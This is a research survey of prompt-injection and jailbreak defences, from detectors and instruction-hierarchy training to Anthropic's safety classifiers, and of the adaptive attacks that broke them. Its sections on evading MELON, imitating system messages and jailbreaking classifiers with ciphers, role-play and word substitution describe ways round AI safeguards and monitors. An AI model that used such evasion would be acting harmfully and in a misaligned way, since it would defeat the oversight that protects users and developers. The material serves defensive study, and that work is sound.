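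Many of the texts that got past the detectors read like routine office messages, such as a note that company policy requires a certain step whenever a meeting is rescheduled. An email asking for a copy of the signed contract by Friday is a normal request if it comes from the user's solicitor, but it may be attempted theft if it comes from a stranger. A detector that uses only the text must give both emails the same score, so it blocks both or neither. It would need information about who sent the email, whether the user was expecting it and where the contract would go to tell the two apart.

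Obvious attacks are much easier to detect. Munirathinam, an independent researcher, used 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks to test a detector that looks for known phrases. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler indirect injections.

A detector can also fail on new documents even when no attacker has adapted to it. Another of Munirathinam's detectors looks for sudden changes in writing style. It got a perfect score on a benchmark he had generated himself, but missed all 30 injections in a set of 50 new business documents.

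### False alarms when attacks are rare

In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant reads a million documents, 100 of which contain injections. Its detector catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents.

| | Injections | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the detector's 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. In general, if a share *π* of documents contain injections, and the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

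Even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still be right in only about 1% of its alarms. If attackers adapted until it caught just ten, about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. Someone who spent a minute on each alarm would need four weeks of full-time work to find those ten.

For half the alarms to be real in the original example, the false positive rate would need to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless document in 11,000. Published tests are usually too small to show such a low rate. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each tool result contained an injection, and it raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. If those tasks were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per task at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Protect AI's detector wrongly interrupted 62%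 of the same tasks, including one where the tool had returned only a hotel's rating and some friendly reviews.

### Checks that depend on a secret

DataSentinel checks a document for injected instructions by running it through a separate detection model. It gives that model a randomly chosen key, with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the document that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, DataSentinel treats the document as containing an instruction that the model followed instead.

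Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, made the detection model easier to hijack than a normal one so that it would react to weaker injections. Their training alternates between finding injected text that fools both the detection model and the application's model, and adjusting the detection model to catch that text. They reported almost no false positives and a miss rate of at most 7% on existing attacks. DataSentinel also did well against three adaptive attacks, as long as the attacker's task differed from the user's.

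Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker may know everything except the key, which is sensible because a program can choose a new key for every document. But an attacker can succeed without the key by finding text that redirects the application's model while the detection model still repeats the key.

Nasr and colleagues found such text with reinforcement learning. They took two tasks from the original evaluation, sentiment classification and spam detection, and tried to make the model do one when the user had asked for the other. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy in both directions, about as well as with no defence. The attack redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it. Two similar classification tasks make a narrow test. Liu and colleagues had already reported that DataSentinel was weaker when the injected task was the same as the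 user's, but these tasks were different, and DataSentinel was supposed to detect such injections.

MELON looks for actions that don't depend on what the user asked. At each step, it runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it. Suppose the agent tries to send the contract to a stranger while handling the inbox. If it also tries to email that address in the second run, the instruction probably came from an email rather than the user, so MELON stops the action.

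The two runs may make similar tool calls at different times, so MELON keeps a list of every tool call from the second run. It converts the calls into numerical vectors and raises an alarm if any call in the real run has a similarity above 0.8 to one on the list. For emails, it compares only the recipients because the wording may vary.

Zhu and colleagues reported that, with MELON on GPT-4o, the four fixed attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average. MELON roughly doubled the cost of using the model, and the agent completed 68% of its ordinary tasks, down from 80%. It wrongly stopped nine of the 97 tasks, all of which required the agent to act on instructions in outside content, for example by paying a bill whose text said where to send the money. Zhu and colleagues reasonably consider these real security risks, but a user who wants the bill paid will still find that the assistant doesn't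 work. MELON also checks only tool calls, and 73% of 66 attacks that it missed worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something.

MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run or being unable to write text that behaves differently in it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, because it found by chance texts that took effect only in the real run. When the attacking model was given the design, it quickly learned to make its instructions depend on the user's task, and succeeded 95% of the time. Varying the neutral request would not stop these attacks, because an instruction tied to the user's real task would stay inactive under every version.

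The MELON paper's full title calls the defence provable. The proof covers a version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages their similarity scores. If the expected score under attack is *μ* and the alarm threshold is *θ*, with *μ* above *θ*, the chance of missing an attack is at most exp(−2*n*(*μ* − *θ*)²). For *μ* = 0.7, *θ* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, this bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. But the bound requires independent scores, and an attacker who makes an instruction depend on the real task lowers all the scores together. The bound no longer applies once *μ* falls below *θ*.

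### Pop-ups that look harmless

Web agents face a similar difficulty when they read pages as images. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested defences on their 360 pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups that led to harmful destinations. They counted an attack as successful if the agent typed into a fake sign-in form, granted a permission or requested a malicious file before the defence stepped in. One kind of agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

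Adaptive attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time on average across ten defences for the first kind, and 92.0% across eleven for the second. Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so adaptation explains only part of these averages. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for four of these defences.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive | With page elements, fixed | With page elements, adaptive |
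|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | not tested | 89.3 | not tested |
| WARD-2B (detects hostile pages) | 91.5 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard (detects hostile screenshots) | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction (checks actions against the task) | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| ICD (shows the agent examples of caution) | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

Adapting the attack made the clearest difference against SnapGuard, but SnapGuard's good result on the fixed pages was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and the plain borders around many of the test pages triggered that check. DeAction's problem was false alarms, which it raised in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the agent that received page elements.

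Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every fixed attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

The attacker in this test was weak, a small open model (Qwen3-VL-8B) with no access to the defences' weights and at most ten tries per page. A stronger attacker could probably do better, which makes the failures more worrying for anyone relying on these defences. But the agent under attack was the same small model, and about nine in ten of the fixed pages worked on it when it had no defence. The pages also worked on two other open models, at average rates between 84% and 95%. These results don't show how often a leading commercial agent would click.

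### Keeping only the relevant sentences

MINE, from Qualcomm's AI research group, keeps the parts of a document that seem relevant to the user's question and discards the rest, without trying to recognise attacks. This relies on injected text being irrelevant to the question, as an advertisement would be to a question about architecture.

It first splits the document into short passages and converts the question and each passage into vectors. It then gives each passage *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them to maximise

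−½ log(1 − *c*²) − 0.4 × Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ²

Here *c* is the cosine similarity between the question and the weighted average of the passages, and *d*ᵢ is the distance of passage *i* from that average. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises passages that don't fit with the others. After 20 rounds of adjustment, the model receives only the passages with the highest weights, five for a short document and 40 for a long one.

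With MINE, fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time in question-answering tests with three models, on short documents and on documents of about 4,000 words. Accuracy on clean documents was 92.2% with MINE and 92.5% without it. Dropping the second term and keeping only the passages most similar to the question left average attack success rates of 8 to 11% on two of the models, compared with about 0.5% for MINE.

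Phan and colleagues then tested MINE against an attacker who knew the method and all its settings. They hid the instruction in passages that matched the document's subject and placed one at each end of the document. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones, where accuracy also fell to 65%.

This is a better test than most developers give their own defences, but it is limited. The researchers tried only one basic attack design, in which one of two passages was optimised against MINE, and only on Llama 3.1 70B. They don't report a long search that learns from each failure, like those Nasr and colleagues ran, so 23.2% is better read as a minimum for what a persistent attacker would achieve. They also tested MINE on an agent's tool calls, but only with fixed attacks.

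The method suits questions with short answers. It seems less likely to help someone who asks for a summary of an inbox, because every email is relevant and a good summary may need more than five passages.

### The case for using them anyway

Most attackers won't run an adaptive search. Many will copy text that worked elsewhere, and a defence that needs little compute can stop some of these attacks. Prompt repetition's only overhead is the extra tokens, and in the GPT-4o tests it cut the success of fixed attacks by more than 40% with no loss of utility. PromptGuard's larger version has 86 million parameters, about 1/800 as many as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so it takes little compute to run. Nasr and colleagues broke all four detectors but still call them a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

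A false alarm also does less harm if the developer chooses a mild response. A detector that hides every flagged email will hide some legitimate ones. If the detector instead makes the assistant ask the user before sending anything outside the company, a false alarm only adds a click, which might be acceptable even at a 1% false positive rate.

Adding more detectors helps against known attacks, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated, and an attacker can look for text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Munirathinam found that an attack designed against his writing-style detector got past it in all 20 attempts, while his full set of detectors caught all 20. The attack targeted only that detector, so the result doesn't show how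 well the full set would work against someone trying to evade all of it.

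## Training a model to rank instructions and refuse attacks

A developer who controls a model's training can try to change how the model treats a stranger's email, instead of adding warnings or filters. The developer trains the model on many examples of conflicting instructions or attacks, each paired with the correct response. Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked work this way, and all three failed against adaptive attacks. Newer methods that generate attacks during training have done better, but attackers still sometimes succeed.

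### How OpenAI first taught the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of access, and the researchers proposed training models to rank instructions in a similar way. The system message, which then came from the application's developer, ranked highest, followed by the user's messages. Text from tools ranked lowest.

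A lower-level instruction isn't necessarily an attack. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should speak Spanish. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. A misaligned instruction either opposes the higher-level one, as when a user demands that the chatbot sell a car for a dollar, or is unrelated to it, as when a user asks about fluid dynamics. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can continue without following it, and refuse if it can't.

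To make aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish". They split each request into pieces (here, "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines") and placed the pieces at different levels of the ranking. The model being trained learned to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

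For most misaligned examples, the target was the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. The researchers took examples of a model browsing the web and trained a second model to insert instructions into the search results, rewarding it whenever the insertions confused the original model. The target was the answer that went with the clean results. In the inbox case, this would be the summary the assistant would have written without the stranger's line.

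For tasks such as translation, Wallace and colleagues used a different method, treating every instruction inside the text to be translated as misaligned. They gave a model an extra warning not to follow such instructions and used GPT-4 to discard the answers in which the injection had still worked. They then trained on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so the model learned to behave as if it had been warned.

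They used these examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning made the target answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewarded answers that scored highly on a separate model trained on people's preferences. They also put a comparison model through both stages without the hierarchy examples.

The trained model was up to 63% more robust than the comparison model, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. It was also up to 34% more robust against kinds of attack left out of its training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Just describing the ranking in the system message gave much less protection. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites the same result from a later benchmark, IHEval.

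The jailbreak result is hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so ranking the system above the user can't explain why the model refused more of them. Training may have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack. It also refused more often when given harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks or innocent questions about its system message. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work.

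### The ranking in 2026

OpenAI has since added a developer level between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the resulting rule as a procedure. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from system to developer, user and tool. At each level, the model narrows the set of acceptable responses if it can:

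- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets
- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, if none does

For example, if the developer requires answers in English, a user's request for a short answer narrows the acceptable responses to short English ones. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model ignores the request because no response can satisfy both instructions.

This rule resolves conflicts, but the stranger's email may not conflict with anything. The assistant can both summarise the inbox and forward the contract, and the rule, read literally, would have it do so unless a higher instruction forbids it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned and training the model never to follow instructions it found while browsing. OpenAI's Model Spec avoids it by giving tool output no authority unless someone higher in the ranking delegates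 it, so a user can still tell the assistant to follow the steps in a document. A test that used only contradictory instructions would miss attacks like the theft of the contract.

The October 2026 Spec places the ranking under the heading of faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz found that the ranking is fundamentally unchanged and that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level. The new text does list manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, and it tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. It also moves the duty to control side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. An attacker might be able to override it too if the model mistakes the attacker's text for the user's.

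Newsroom America describes a new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec on how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to interpret what people want. The German trade publication KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), calls this the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. It also matters for security, because an attacker may have planted one of the memories, and guidance on using them can't prevent harm unless the model also has information about where each one came from.

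### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only two categories, trusted instructions and untrusted data. Ordinary code puts each in its own part of the prompt, marks the parts with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The developers then train the model on prompts whose data contains an injected instruction. If *x* is such a prompt and *y*⁺ is a correct answer to the real instruction, training minimises

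−log π(*y*⁺ | *x*)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. As Wallace and colleagues point out, this method teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the data part, whereas the hierarchy teaches it to follow the compatible ones. Ignoring them all suits a program that only summarises documents. It suits an assistant less well if its user sometimes wants it to follow a document's instructions.

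SecAlign adds a second answer, *y*⁻, which obeys the injected instruction. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since training began, so that *r*(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*), where π₀ is the starting model. Training then minimises

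−log σ(*β* × [*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)])

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and *β* controls how strongly the gap between the two answers affects the loss. At the start, both values of *r* are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With *β* = 0.1, it falls to about 0.05 once the gap reaches 30. StruQ's training only makes the correct answer more probable, while SecAlign's also directly penalises the hijacked one. Meta SecAlign, a later version released as an open model, extends the approach to agents.

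Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tested. They used the test from StruQ's original evaluation, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning added text before the data. Most of the successful texts against StruQ and similar defences imitated a system message in ordinary words. StruQ's code can delete forged tokens but can't catch every sentence that sounds like a system message. The success of these imitations fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who is speaking from style.

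Meta SecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against the model 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of cases. A related version, SecAlign++, resisted PIArena's adaptive attack much better, but those tests used different tasks and a different attacker, and PIArena's attacker may have stopped too soon.

Jia and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). They argued that researchers should test defences against adaptive attacks, using varied tasks and injected instructions, and check whether a defence damages the model's general abilities. Existing defences did less well in these tests than their developers had reported.

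### Disrupting the internal states behind harmful answers

Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, changes the internal activations that accompany harmful text. Many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so its developers hoped disrupting the answer would work whatever the prompt.

The training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. Let *h*₀ and *h* be the activations of the original and the trained model at chosen layers. For a harmful text *u* and a harmless text *v*, training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

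*a* × max(0, cos(*h*₀(*u*), *h*(*u*))) + *b* × ‖*h*₀(*v*) − *h*(*v*)‖

The first term falls to zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones, which should stop the model from continuing coherently. The second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values, so that the model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack achieved a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. Human attackers in an earlier study by Li and colleagues broke the same method (labelled RR in that study) on about half of the test behaviours. Circuit Breakers probably fails because its training disrupts only activations similar to those in its sample of harmful text, so an attacker can search for a prompt that produces a harmful answer through other activations.

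### Why fixed training attacks generalise poorly

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why training on a fixed set of attacks fails. The published sets are small, so a model can learn their features instead of a general rule. Attackers can also write attacks that resemble none of the examples. SecAlign's loss, for instance, measures the model's preference only on the injections in its training data.

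*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes an automated search that got past a trained defence by rewriting an order as someone's account of work they had already done. The rewritten text contained no command and nothing that looked like the attacks the model had learned to reject.

Research on image classifiers had led to the same problem and a partial remedy, called adversarial training. The idea is to find the most damaging attack on the current version of the model at each step and train on that. If *θ* stands for the model's weights, *L* for its error, and Δ for the set of changes an attacker may make to an input *x* whose correct label is *y*, the objective is

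min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

A fixed training set replaces the inner search for *δ* with a list of attacks made in advance. Once the model learns to resist those attacks, the set contains no harder ones to train it on. Wallace and colleagues, for example, trained their attacking model to confuse the original GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than the version they were training.

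Optimising attacks during training gives the model harder examples as it improves, but it protects only against the kinds of attack that the search covers. For images, Δ, the set of changes an attacker can make, usually contains only tiny changes to pixels. For an email, Δ includes almost anything the attacker could write, and no program can search all of it.

### Training against a live attacker

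Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, put an attacking model inside the training loop. Each task in their dataset has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response. One training step works as follows:

1. An attacking model without safety training proposes a message for the slot.
2. It tries the message on the current version of the model and learns whether the response broke the rule.
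3. It revises the message and tries again until it stops or runs out of attempts.
4. The final message goes into the slot, the model gives several responses, and the program grades them.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more probable.

The attacking model's weights stay fixed, but its attacks become harder to resist because it develops them against a defending model that keeps improving. Training also included tasks such as writing and tool use so that the defending model wouldn't lose its other abilities.

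The training tasks are simple because failure on a difficult task doesn't show whether the model disobeyed the instruction ranking or lacked the ability. An attacker could exploit this by making a task harder, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. Grading by code also avoids the risk that the model in training learns to fool a model acting as judge.

A model might still earn rewards by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". The dataset therefore includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message says isn't secret, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, so attack results alone would have favoured the resulting model. But the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%,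 and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Training on the full dataset raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model improved on several tests unlike its training tasks, including conversations in which users contradicted developers, where robustness rose from 83% to 95%. Robustness stayed at 86% when system and developer messages conflicted. The model also became a little less pleasant to use, as its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on typical ChatGPT questions fell from 71% to 66%.

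When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% for the original model to 0.7% for the trained one, with little loss of helpfulness. The trained model also resisted all the attacks in OpenAI's internal prompt injection benchmark, compared with 44% for the original. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and on another benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%.

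Guo and colleagues also ran an adaptive test with 127 paid remote workers, who could refine their attacks after each attempt. Everyone who broke a given task type on a given system shared a bounty, usually $510, which gave them a reason to persist with hard tasks and keep successful attacks to themselves. The table shows the results for about 270 assignments per system. The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each response for violations of the ranking.

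| System | Average attempts per assignment | Assignments in which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The workers tried harder against the trained model and succeeded much less often. But they attacked it on the same types of task it was trained on, such as protecting a PIN, so the result is weaker evidence about how well an agent would resist hostile emails.

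When the researchers froze the trained model and trained an attacking model against it, the attack success rate started low but kept climbing. Adding the monitor slowed the climb considerably. Against fixed attacks, the monitor and similar additions had helped the trained model little, and some had made it less robust. A developer relying on the fixed tests might therefore have removed a safeguard that helps against attackers who adapt.

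Claude Opus 5's low attack success rate on Anthropic's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark calls for the same caution, because that benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks.

### Teaching rank instead of suspicion

A model can do well on many hierarchy tests by learning to distrust text that looks malicious, without learning which instructions outrank others. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training examples that rule this out. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Both requests are harmless, so only their rank shows which the model should follow. The researchers trained two models on such pairs with DPO. On samples from eight benchmarks that contained no conflicts, the models performed about as well as before.

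Other work changes the training objective. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions in five levels and weights the loss by the severity of a violation, on the principle that breaking a platform's safety rule is worse than breaking a rule near the bottom of the hierarchy. *HIPO* (2026) uses constrained reinforcement learning and an even mix of conflicting and compatible instructions, to keep the model from becoming too cautious. Both methods still need testing against attackers who adapt, because a model that learns to rank the training examples better can still fail on text unlike those examples.

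### Checking each action against the user's task

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* proposes RETA, a defence that trains a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. The paper argues that this is more useful than checking whether text resembles an injection, as most defences do, because an attacker can change the result of that check by rewording the text. Rewording doesn't change the user's request. If the user asked only for a summary of an email, sending a contract isn't part of the task, however the attacker words the email.

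RETA's training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model practises on a frozen copy of the original model, and the developers save every injection that works. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, so RETA's attacker also earns a reward for strategies that its earlier successes don't cover. In the second stage, the developers use the saved attacks to train the defended model by reinforcement learning. Before acting on a tool result, the model reasons in writing about whether the action serves the user's task. It earns rewards for this reasoning, for rejecting the attacker's task and for completing the user's task.

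The argument for RETA relies partly on the developers' tests of older defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defence roughly doubled when the attacks were adaptive rather than static. But the developers ran the static attacks on 420 cases and, to save computing power, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

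The same choice makes RETA's results more impressive if its adaptive tests also used vulnerable cases. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. If each attack ran on 40 cases, these averages equal 7 and 9 successes out of 240 attempts per model. The developers also report that RETA preserved most of the models' utility, with and without an attack.

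These numbers are small, but the attackers could observe only the agent's behaviour, not its weights. RETA also leaves the decision to a model that has just read the attacker's text. An email claiming that the summary can't be prepared without sending the contract targets the reasoning that is supposed to catch the attack. Ye and colleagues' success with forged reasoning is another reason to test this reasoning against a stronger attacker.

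### Building the source of text into the model

All these methods hope that a model will learn to use role markers consistently. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev and colleagues proposed a direct measure of whether it does. They take a short extra question with a recognisable answer and place it once among the instructions and once inside the data. The separation score is

(questions answered only when placed among the instructions) / (all questions answered when placed among the instructions)

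A model that treated data purely as data would score 1. None of the tested models reliably separated instructions from data, and rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model either helped little or made it less useful. The measure uses harmless questions and no attacker, so a high score would not show that a model can resist a deliberate attack.

Some researchers have tried to put the distinction into the model's architecture. A language model normally turns each token into a vector that depends on the token alone, and the role marker may be thousands of tokens away. Instructional Segment Embedding, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes, adds a learned vector for the role to every token:

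input vector = vector for the token + vector for its role

The word "send" then enters the model as a different vector in an email than in a user's request, and an attacker can't change the role vector by writing more text. This gives training a more reliable signal, but it doesn't enforce the boundary. The later layers still combine the email with everything else and don't have to use the role, so the model has to learn from training what to do with it.

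Hierarchy training also depends on the application assigning the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that this training makes correct labelling a security requirement, because a model trained to trust privileged roles will give more weight to anything that carries their labels. Suppose the email assistant repeats the stranger's instruction in a summary of the inbox, and the application includes that summary in the next day's developer message. The instruction now has the developer's authority, and a model that has learned the ranking well is more likely to obey it.

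## Classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content

Training makes a model refuse more attacks, but persistent attackers still find prompts that work. Developers of the most capable models therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content and can block them even when the model would have complied.

Screening for dangerous content is easier in one respect than detecting injections, because whether content is forbidden often depends only on the text, not on who asked for it. These classifiers do not stop the theft of the contract, which involves no dangerous subject.

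Anthropic has published two generations of a system of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers.

### From a written list to a trained filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built the first generation:

1. The developers write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas.
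2. They use Claude to generate a large number of requests and answers in every category on the list.
3. They vary this material, translating it into other languages and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train two classifiers on the result, one for requests and one for answers. To reduce false positives, they also train them on a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor.

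The output classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new kind of attack, the developers edit the list of rules, generate new examples and retrain, without waiting for real cases. But the classifiers learn only from the disguises in the generated examples, so an attacker can look for one the developers didn't include.

### Two versions with different results

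The best-known results for the first generation come from two versions. The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic invited outsiders to attack. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for practical use.

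Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and refused less. In a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant.

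The prototype that resisted human attackers was therefore impractical, and the practical version had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% come from different versions, so quoting them together would describe a system that Anthropic had not tested.

Anthropic next opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a team) did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing revealing words with harmless ones.

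The demonstration helped the attackers in two ways. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning a real attack would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have updated them as attacks came in.

### Checking the answer together with the request

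Because the output classifier checked only the answer, attackers could get past it with output obfuscation, such as having the model call chemical reagents "food flavourings". Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the request and the answer so far each time the model produces another small batch of tokens.

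Screening whole exchanges needed no special training. The researchers reused their input classifier, which they had trained from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so using it to check answers increased the computation the safeguards needed by half.

The researchers compared the old and new systems by paying outsiders to attack both. Participants tried to get harmful answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight.

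Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier also worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

### Running the expensive check less often

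To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues next split the exchange classifier into a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't affect the user, so the developers can set the first threshold low.

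If the first classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *q* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Newer classifiers and other efficiencies reduced the total to less than a fifth of the compute used by the single exchange classifier.

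The first classifier uses less compute, and the second runs only on exchanges that the first flags, so an attack can get through by evading either one. The researchers therefore set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming.

Outside participants in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, but no participant got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anyone relying on the bounty results alone would have had reason to think that no such jailbreak existed.

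### A probe that reuses the model's own calculations

The first stage was now most of the cost, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for something cheaper. As a model writes each token, it computes a long list of internal activations and normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe's score *z*ₜ and its estimate *p*ₜ of the probability that the exchange is harmful are

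*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Training determines the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The score for a single token is unreliable, and one odd token could block a harmless answer. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

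*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

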